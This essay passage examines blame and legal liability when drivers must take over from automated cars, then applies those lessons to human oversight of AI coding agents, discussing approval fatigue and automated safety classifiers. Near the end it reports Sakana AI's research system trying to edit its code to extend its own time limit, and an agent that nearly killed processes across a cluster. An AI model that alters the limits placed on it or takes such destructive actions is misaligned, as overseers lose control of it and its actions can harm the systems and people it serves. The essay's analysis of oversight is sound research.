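Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The judgment could still change, because Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court of appeals for Florida and two neighbouring states. Business groups supported the appeal in July in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), objecting that the punitive damages are almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*.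 In the newest filing, from November, Tesla again asks the court to throw out the verdict because of McGee's recklessness, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*.

The percentages determine who pays, but they do not measure moral blame. Legal shares must add up to 100, so a jury that assigns more fault to the maker must assign less to the driver. Moral blame does not have to be divided this way. McGee could deserve all the blame for reaching for his phone, and Tesla could still deserve a great deal for continuing to offer Autopilot to a driver it had shut out 23 times.

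### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, borrowed the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for cases where people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the company behind it. Her main cases are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. She argues that public accounts of both accidents stressed the operators' mistakes and played down the design that had made those mistakes likely.

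Supervising drivers are obvious candidates for this position because they are the people nearest to the crash and the maker has already assigned them the fault in its warnings. A company that expects drivers to take the blame also has less reason to improve its monitoring or lengthen its warnings. Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite Elish in support of a similar concern, that people may not be sufficiently able or motivated to prevent harm when a system lacks proper human control.

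The term "moral crumple zone" does not fit every operator who gets blamed, because Elish's definition requires that the operator had little control. Vasquez and McGee could both have prevented a death by looking at the road, so their blame is not simply a product of the system around them. The Tempe prosecution still resembles a moral crumple zone in that the law punished one employee, while the company that had removed her colleague and delayed the brakes faced no charge. In the Key Largo case, a jury did not put all the blame on the driver, at least for the purpose of paying damages. A better example of a moral crumple zone would be a driver who watched the road the whole time but was blamed when the car, after an hour of faultless driving, followed the old white line without warning.

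### How people divide the blame

Psychologists have used invented crashes to test the intuitions that jurors and newspaper readers bring to such cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to judge cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver steered, and the second driver could override. Either could be a person or a machine. In some cases, the main driver was driving safely until the second wrongly intervened. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

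When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. A silent failure at Level 2 fits the second case, because the car errs and the driver fails to correct the error. Awad and colleagues inferred that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries may therefore be poorly suited to setting safety standards for these cars.

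In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du found what looks like the opposite bias. In four experiments, 1,045 participants read about crashes of partly automated cars caused either by the human or by the automation. They judged the crashes caused by automation more harshly, blamed the automation and its creators more, and wanted more compensation for the victims. The two results are compatible, because each crash in Liu and Du's experiments had a single culprit, whereas in the cases that matter for supervision both the driver and the automation are at fault. People may be hard on a machine that causes a crash alone but lenient towards it when a driver could have stepped in.

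A third study bears most directly on the fair-chance argument. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including Abbink, the Delft advocate of shared control, asked whether people consider a driver's ability when they assign responsibility. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022) reports that participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the car or its maker.

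The participants were not necessarily wrong, since they may have blamed the driver for relying on the system at all, which is the reply about prior choice. But they would then have to explain why a legal and widely advertised choice deserves so much blame. It is also uncertain how well such judgements predict verdicts, because participants read a short invented story while jurors may hear weeks of testimony about a car's design. The jury in the Key Largo case gave the driver twice the maker's share of responsibility, as these experiments would suggest, but it also ordered the maker to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which would be surprising given their results.

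If Beckers and colleagues are right, jurors may accept an expert witness's testimony that a driver could hardly have reacted in time and still blame her. A judge could ask them to decide separately whether she had a fair chance to avoid the crash and, if not, who deprived her of it.

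## How the law divides responsibility at handover

Whether a driver had a fair chance to avoid a crash depends partly on what the law expected of her at that moment, and at Level 3 those expectations can change within seconds. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 110 km/h while its owner reads on her phone. The car issues a takeover request that gives her ten seconds to respond. A crash could happen before the request, four seconds after it while she is still reading, one second after she takes the wheel, or twelve seconds after the request if she ignores it.

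British, German and Chinese laws divide responsibility at handover differently. They also separate punishment from compensation, so a person who escapes prosecution, or her insurer, may still have to pay compensation.

### Britain: an immunity that runs out

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge". This is someone who sits where she could control an authorised self-driving vehicle, has its self-driving feature switched on, and is not controlling it. While she has this role, she commits no offence through the way the car drives, for example if it breaks the speed limit or hits a road worker before it has prompted her to take over.

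The Act treats her as the driver for other purposes. PACTS (2024), a British transport safety council, lists roadworthiness, maintenance and resuming control on request among her duties. Her immunity does not cover her own condition, such as being drunk. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau, each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and will be named in a public register.

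The Act calls the takeover request a transition demand and the time allowed for it the transition period. The user keeps her immunity until that period ends. If it lasts ten seconds and she keeps reading, she is immune at four seconds but not at twelve. Even after losing her immunity, she is not liable under the Act for vehicle behaviour that she did not bring about, so a prosecutor would have to rely on her own failure to respond to the request. She also stays immune if the offence results from the car's breach of a particular handover requirement in its authorisation.

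If she takes the wheel after six seconds and crashes a second later, she is no longer the user-in-charge by then. She is still immune if the offence results from something the car did before she took over, unless the offence also results from her driving worse than "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances".

The standard a court applies to her depends largely on what counts as the circumstances. If they include her reading a few seconds earlier, as the law allowed, the court should compare her with a careful driver who has only just looked up. But if they include only the road and the traffic, it will compare her with someone who had been watching all along. English civil courts hold learners to the standard of an experienced driver, which shows that judges can be reluctant to lower it. The first reading fits this Act better, because Parliament chose to let her look away.

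In court, the user has to prove that she was in charge of a self-driving car at the relevant time and that the transition period had not ended, and she will probably need the car's data to do so. If she claims that the car did not meet its handover requirement, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

None of these sections was in force in the official text of August 2024. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

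### Germany: looking away while remaining the driver

Germany has had rules for Level 3 since 2017. Under its Road Traffic Act, as reproduced in *§§ 1* by the legal publisher Haufe, a person who switches on and uses the automation is still the driver, even though she is not steering. She may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive, so that she can resume control at any time.

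According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, a driver must take over without delay if the automated system asks her to, or if she recognises, or ought to recognise, that the conditions for using it properly no longer hold.

The Act does not specify how many seconds a driver has to take over. It requires her to do so "without delay", which in German law means without culpable hesitation. If a crash came after four seconds, a court would ask why she had not yet responded. Putting down her phone and checking the mirrors would be a good reason, but wanting to finish an article would not. This standard fits drivers' real abilities better than a fixed period would, but a driver cannot know in advance how long a court will allow.

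The two countries differ even more when the car fails to issue a request. If snow has covered the lane markings and the car drives on, a German driver may be at fault for not taking over, provided the problem was obvious. A British user-in-charge would be immune from prosecution for the way the car drove, even if she had watched it happen. The German duty gives drivers a reason to step in when they notice a failure, but it is hard to reconcile with permission to look away, because someone reading a phone may miss what is obvious to anyone watching the road. To be fair to drivers, courts would have to limit the duty to signs that someone reading a phone would notice, such as a violent jolt or other drivers' horns.

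German law makes compensation much simpler. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage caused by its operation whether or not anyone was at fault. The only exception is *force majeure*, which generally does not cover technical faults. The driver is liable too, and the law presumes she was at fault unless she proves she took due care. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The car must record when the system was on and when it issued takeover requests, which helps show whether the driver was late or the system failed.

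The victim therefore receives compensation at all four moments on the timeline, and the insurer and the manufacturer can argue afterwards about who pays. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider that argument the biggest unresolved problem for the spread of these cars. In Germany, a victim's most direct claim is against the keeper's insurer, so S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is too simple.

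### China: the maker answers while the system is on

The Chinese government has proposed moving responsibility further towards makers. Its draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law went to the legislature for a first reading on 25 August 2026 (Xinhua, *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions*, 2026). Public comment was open until 26 September (MLex, *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft had passed no further reading by then, so legislators could still change it.

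If an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is on, the police would deal with the car's manufacturer or importer. A company that believes the violation had nothing to do with the function would have to prove it, according to *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, an unofficial guide to the draft.

The change in China's draft traffic law is narrower than the headline of Huang's *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (2026) suggests. The draft's article on automakers covers violations, such as speeding or running a red light. Compensation after a crash follows the draft's general rules. Compulsory insurance pays first, the parties at fault cover most of the rest, and manufacturers are liable for defective products.

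The chapter on automated cars has no separate rule for the time after a takeover request. Read literally, it makes the maker responsible for a violation twelve seconds after the request if the function is still on. The maker could object that the owner ignored the request, but would find it hard to show that the violation was unrelated to a function that was driving the car. Once the owner takes over, the ordinary rules for drivers apply.

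| Moment of the crash | Britain (Act not yet in force) | Germany | China (draft, violations only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any request | User immune | Driver at fault only if she missed something obvious | Maker or importer |
| 4 s after the request, still reading | User immune | Driver at fault if her delay was culpable | Maker or importer |
| 7 s after, having taken over at 6 s | User answers if she drove worse than a careful driver would have | Driver, unless she proves due care | Driver |
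| 12 s after, no response | User loses her immunity, with one exception | Driver very probably at fault | Maker or importer |

The British column covers criminal offences, with an assumed transition period of ten seconds. The German column covers the driver's own fault, and the keeper is liable to the victim in every row.

### Where the driver answers throughout

A Level 2 driver would be responsible in every row of the table, even when the car fails without warning. UN Regulation 171, under which many countries approve these systems, leaves responsibility with the driver. In Germany, turning away from the road while using only driver assistance can still count as negligence, according to a paper from the federal parliament, the Bundestag. The British immunity applies only to cars authorised as self-driving.

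The Chinese draft treats cars with only driver assistance as ordinary cars. The law professor Zheng Zhifeng defends this distinction in an interview that 刘 published in *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), arguing that a person using driver assistance is still driving. A clear legal line should discourage makers from advertising assistance as self-driving, but it does not make the driver's task easier.

Since 2019, a Dutch law on experiments has allowed the government to permit tests of automated vehicles with a remote driver instead of one on board. These permits do not give private owners an immunity like Britain's. Hands-off city driving supervised by the driver is also Level 2, so if the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approves such a system, the driver remains responsible.

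### A switch in law and a gradual recovery

With a ten-second transition period in Britain, a driver who crashed 9.9 seconds after a request would be immune, but an equally able driver who crashed after 10.1 seconds would not. At 110 km/h, the two crashes would be about six metres apart. No single deadline can match drivers' recovery times, because they vary so much. In the on-road research mentioned earlier, drivers' visual attention could take at least 15 seconds to return to its normal level, and the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than 25 seconds to resume control.

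A fixed period still has advantages, because the driver can learn it, the car can record when it ends, and a court does not have to estimate how distracted she was. The more serious problem arises when she takes over early. A British user who takes the wheel after three seconds gives up her full immunity, though she would have kept it for another seven if she had gone on reading. The Act partly corrects this by protecting her from the consequences of what the car did before she took over, but that protection depends on how well she drives in the first few seconds, when she is least able to drive well.

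Legislators could instead hold drivers to a lower standard for a short time after a takeover. But a driver who has recovered quickly might use the lower standard to excuse carelessness. A court could limit the excuse to errors caused by an incomplete picture of the traffic, such as missing a car in the next lane, and deny it to a driver who took the wheel and then accelerated for no reason.

Switching liability at handover can also lead to disputes about the last moments before a crash. In November 2026 the Russian government submitted a bill that would base liability on who controlled the car at the moment of the crash, taking into account its level of automation and recorded data, according to Vedomosti's *В Госдуму внесли законопроект о правилах эксплуатации беспилотных автомобилей* (2026). If courts considered only that moment, a system that switched itself off just before impact, as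 Autopilot did 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash, would leave the driver responsible for a situation she had no part in creating. The British Act avoids this by basing responsibility on what the car did while it was still driving. The Chinese draft holds the maker responsible for violations that happen while the function is on, so it will need a rule for violations that happen just after the function switches off.

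EU law avoids the handover problem in fully automated cars by forbidding handover while the car is moving. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages quote a 2022 regulation under which a fully automated vehicle with a driver's seat may switch between manual and automated mode only when standing still. This is close to the strict dual-mode vehicle discussed earlier, and nobody has to judge how fast its owner recovered. The regulation does not apply to Level 3 cars, and so far manufacturers can get EU approval for at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

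### Paying the victim and satisfying tracing

A German keeper may be a leasing company that has never had the car on its premises. It pays because the law assigns it the risk, whether or not it understands the automation. This helps the victim but does nothing to satisfy tracing. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* describes a workshop where experts similarly warned that the underlying problem may persist if the law merely declares someone accountable.

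Holding the manufacturer responsible for crashes comes closer to meeting the tracing condition, because its staff can understand the system. In the earlier example, an engineer knew that a four-second warning was too short but regarded crashes as the driver's concern. If her company has to answer for them, she has a reason to lengthen the warning. *热点回应丨自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么* (崔, 2026) reports that the law professor Wu Shenkuo makes this argument for the Chinese draft. He thinks the draft puts pressure on the companies, which have more control over the system and know more about it than drivers do.

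The burden of proof could strengthen this effect. Li Wenlong, a researcher at Zhejiang University, expects it to lead makers to keep fuller records of what the car detected, what it decided, which software version it used and how it interacted with the person. Investigators could use these records to trace a crash to a design decision, which is one of the properties the Delft researchers wanted. Makers would also have to train owners and truthfully describe the conditions in which the system works. In Britain, an authorisation must specify how a feature switches on and off and where it may operate, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Both requirements could give drivers some of the knowledge that tracing requires.

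Liability gives a company a motive to understand its system, but the company may not act on it. It can treat fines and compensation as a cost of doing business, while nobody with the power to delay a release sees the research on drivers. Tracing depends on whether someone with that power had seen the research before the car went on sale. A rule about who pays after a crash cannot establish this. Regulators could come closer to establishing it by requiring the maker to name the person who approved the length of the warning and to file the evidence that person relied on.

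German law already requires the "technical supervision" of a Level 4 vehicle to be a natural person. This person can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres, and is liable for negligently breaching their duties. A human supervisor fits tracing better than a company's name on a register does, although a supervisor who did not design the software may not know where it fails.

Makers can also avoid the liability by staying at Level 2. S&P Global lists the shift in liability among the main reasons carmakers are moving from Level 3 to advanced Level 2 systems, which offer many of the same features but leave the driver responsible. In China, Level 2 systems have reached 70.5 percent of the passenger car market, according to 崔. A law that protects drivers only when they are allowed to look away therefore gives makers a commercial reason to sell cars that require constant attention.

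## What handover in cars shows about overseeing other AI systems

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal in plain words, plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A programmer can ask one to fix a bug, leave it for an hour, then decide whether to accept its work. The companies that sell agents rely on users to catch mistakes and step in, much as carmakers rely on drivers, and several writers have compared the two roles.

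### Who draws the comparison

Some authors borrow only the idea of levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has a similar scale, in which a Level 3 agent works alone in some conditions but may ask a human to take over. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) notes that the car industry grades autonomy by the operational design domain, the driving task and the fallback.

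Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Their level numbers do not match SAE International's. An agent at their Level 4 works by itself and turns to the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, which is closest to an SAE Level 3 car. At their Level 5, the user can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They treat the level as a design decision, so a developer could make a very capable agent ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as proof that such a scale can be a basis for regulation, but uses Feng and colleagues' scale for agents.

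A scale of levels does not show how well people do their part, and other writers expect them to do it badly. The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) presents Level 2 cars as a warning about the automated "co-pilots" that coders and doctors were beginning to use. Dan Davies, quoted in DSHR's Blog's *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), applies the lesson to offices. If language models replace most managers, he argues, the rest will spend their time checking output that is nearly always fine. He asks how many words a day a manager can check before her mind wanders, and he expects every company to convince itself that its own people can check more. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* extends the concern to medicine, education and law, where a system may improve while the person supervising it gets less practice.

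Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach similar conclusions, mainly from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They argue that to oversee an agent, a user must know what it can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have the chance to intervene in time.

### Attention and reliable agents

Passi and Singh think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users grow complacent. This is also the main finding about supervising cars. The largest set of figures for testing it on agents comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code was built to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

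Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

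Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing users' approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a test environment and may have been less careful than people with their own files at stake. But that would explain the decline only if their indifference grew during the session, and the decline looks much like the vigilance decrement.

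An independent experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), *Looks Fine to Me*, supports the same conclusion. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained an error that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 missed errors for which there were usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

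When a silent error came right after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. A single success may have relaxed them, but the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes and found nothing in their gaze that reliably predicted whether they would catch the error, so cameras may not be a good way to measure supervision.

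Neither experiment compared a reliable agent with an unreliable one, so this research has not tested whether people pay less attention to agents as the agents become more reliable. People do clearly miss errors when nothing flags them.

Experience seems to change how users supervise. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, gives more than 40 percent for users with at least 750 sessions, and reports that the rate of interruptions also rises, from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may be growing complacent, or they may be sensibly moving from approving everything to watching and stepping in. The interruptions show that they are still watching some of the time. But the figures, like the recordings of Autopilot takeovers, leave out cases where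 people should have intervened and didn't.

Users are not always passive. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of these rejections must reflect users' taste rather than danger they detected, but a plan at least gives them something they can judge.

### Ten seconds and three hours

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to move a shop's customer records to a new database. After three hours, the agent asks for permission to delete the old records. In the first hour, it merged a father's record with his son's because it treated customers with the same name and address as duplicates. All the tests pass, because none of them checks for this mistake.

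| | Level 3 car at 110 km/h | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | About ten seconds, if the car detects the problem early enough | As long as the programmer likes |
| Meanwhile | The car covers about 300 metres | The agent waits |
| What the person sees | The road with the cones on it | A short request to delete records |
| What she has to work out | What the traffic is doing now | What the agent decided over three hours |
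| If she does not answer | The car brakes to a stop | The old records stay where they are |
| If she answers badly | A crash within seconds | Lost records, which nobody may notice for months |

The programmer has more time than the driver but has to reconstruct the mistake from a log, whereas the driver can find the cones by looking up. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the database job left a log of 60,000 words, reading it would take more than four hours, longer than the job itself, so the programmer would probably look at the test results and approve.

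A request without context is therefore nearly useless, even with unlimited time. The agent could ask before it merges anything, or show that the old database holds 41,200 customers and the new one 40,950. Passi and Singh recommend such cues over complete logs. In the laboratory they studied, a researcher checked an analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they did not, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier.

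People who review the work of AI agents can also run short of time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

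This does not show that less human review did harm. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. The company they studied gave its staff unlimited AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller effect.

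### The person who clicked "approve"

Passi and Singh warn that users of agents may end up in a moral crumple zone. They point to OpenAI's announcement of an agent for ChatGPT, in which the company told users "you're always in control" because the agent asks before consequential actions. Their warning is a prediction, since they describe no case in which a court or an employer blamed a user for an agent's mistake. Psychologists have used invented car crashes to study how people divide blame between driver and car, but neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Anthropic studied how people divide it between user and agent.

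The prediction is plausible because approvals are recorded. After the father's order history disappears, the log will show that the programmer authorised the deletion, just as a camera may show that a driver was facing the road. Her confidence could also count against her, if she was as sure of the result as most of the participants who missed a silent error.

Whether it would be fair to blame her depends on what she could have found out. She has a poor excuse if the two totals were on the screen and she didn't look, but a good one if she could have found the error only in a 60,000-word log. A company that knows testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands cannot fairly treat a click on "approve" as proof that the user was in control.

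### Stopping without the user

If a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. An AI agent that gets no response from its overseer can often wait, which is simpler and safer than stopping on a motorway. But waiting is not always safe. If an agent stops halfway through moving a shop's orders to a new database, new orders may go to one database while staff look in the other.

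*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines a level at which people supervise the agent, can interrupt it and can reverse its actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. If a programmer approves an agent's deletion of old records, the deletion is no less final, so a developer who wants a safe state has to build one, for example by having the agent archive the records for a month.

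An agent must also be unable to change the limits placed on it. Passi and Singh describe a test of Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Anthropic's automated check is the best-documented attempt to make an agent safe without relying on the user's attention. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that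 the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge the agent's actions just when the automation is having trouble, possibly after hours of doing something else. Level 3 driving is hard to defend because it makes the same demand of drivers, though the agent, unlike a car, waits while the user catches up.

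### What driving leaves out

Nearly everyone who supervises a car can drive one, but a user can ask an agent for a program that she could not write herself. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that skill in the task matters more than familiarity with the tool. Feng and colleagues, however, raise the possibility that some information is so complex that users make the result worse by intervening.

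A crash is also obvious at once, whereas an agent's error may stay hidden. One agent in the biology laboratory had to calculate the average speed of a group of flies but used data from only one fly, and by chance the result was close enough to pass. Passi and Singh report that the team discovered this only by reviewing how the agent had worked. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' hiring example, software scores applicants' recorded video interviews, and the employer invites those above a set mark without receiving an explanation of the scores. A good applicant whom the software rejects is never hired, so the employer has no failure to investigate and no moment at which to take over.

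Nobody needs a licence to run an agent, and no regulator has defined a standard domain for one. Feng and colleagues propose something similar to a domain, an "autonomy certificate" issued by an independent body. It would specify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment, and the developer would have to renew it when either changed. Car regulators could require a similar renewal for software updates. To find an agent's level, however, testers would measure how much help it needs from a person standing by. That person is ready to help, so the certificate would not show whether an ordinary user would be.

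### Does the comparison mislead?

Critics of the comparison can point out that most of an AI agent's mistakes are harmless or reversible, and that software can test the agent's work afterwards. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws lessons from cars but also notes that a language model may produce nonsense while a self-driving car can kill. Applying lessons from cars might then persuade companies to give up on human review even where people have time to do it well, as they seem to when reviewing an agent's plans.

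The difference in stakes from driving is smaller for agents than for chatbots. Anthropic says that its classifier stopped one of its own agents from killing processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which programs run on a computing cluster, and from destroying AI training runs on hundreds of processors. The other objections are stronger, but they concern errors that somebody has noticed. The programmer could pause the agent for as long as she liked if she suspected the duplicates, but she has no reason to. The comparison with driving works well for errors that nobody notices. It is less useful for requests, where the overseer usually lacks context rather than time.

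The disagreement affects policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and would let developers relax approval requirements as agents prove reliable. The evidence from cars suggests that people would then have less practice when they handle the remaining requests. DSHR's Blog describes a hypothetical car so reliable that its owner has to take over less than once a year and hardly drives in between. An agent's user can partly make up for lost practice by studying the work for an afternoon before she answers, if her employer allows the time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers got twice as many changes to check.
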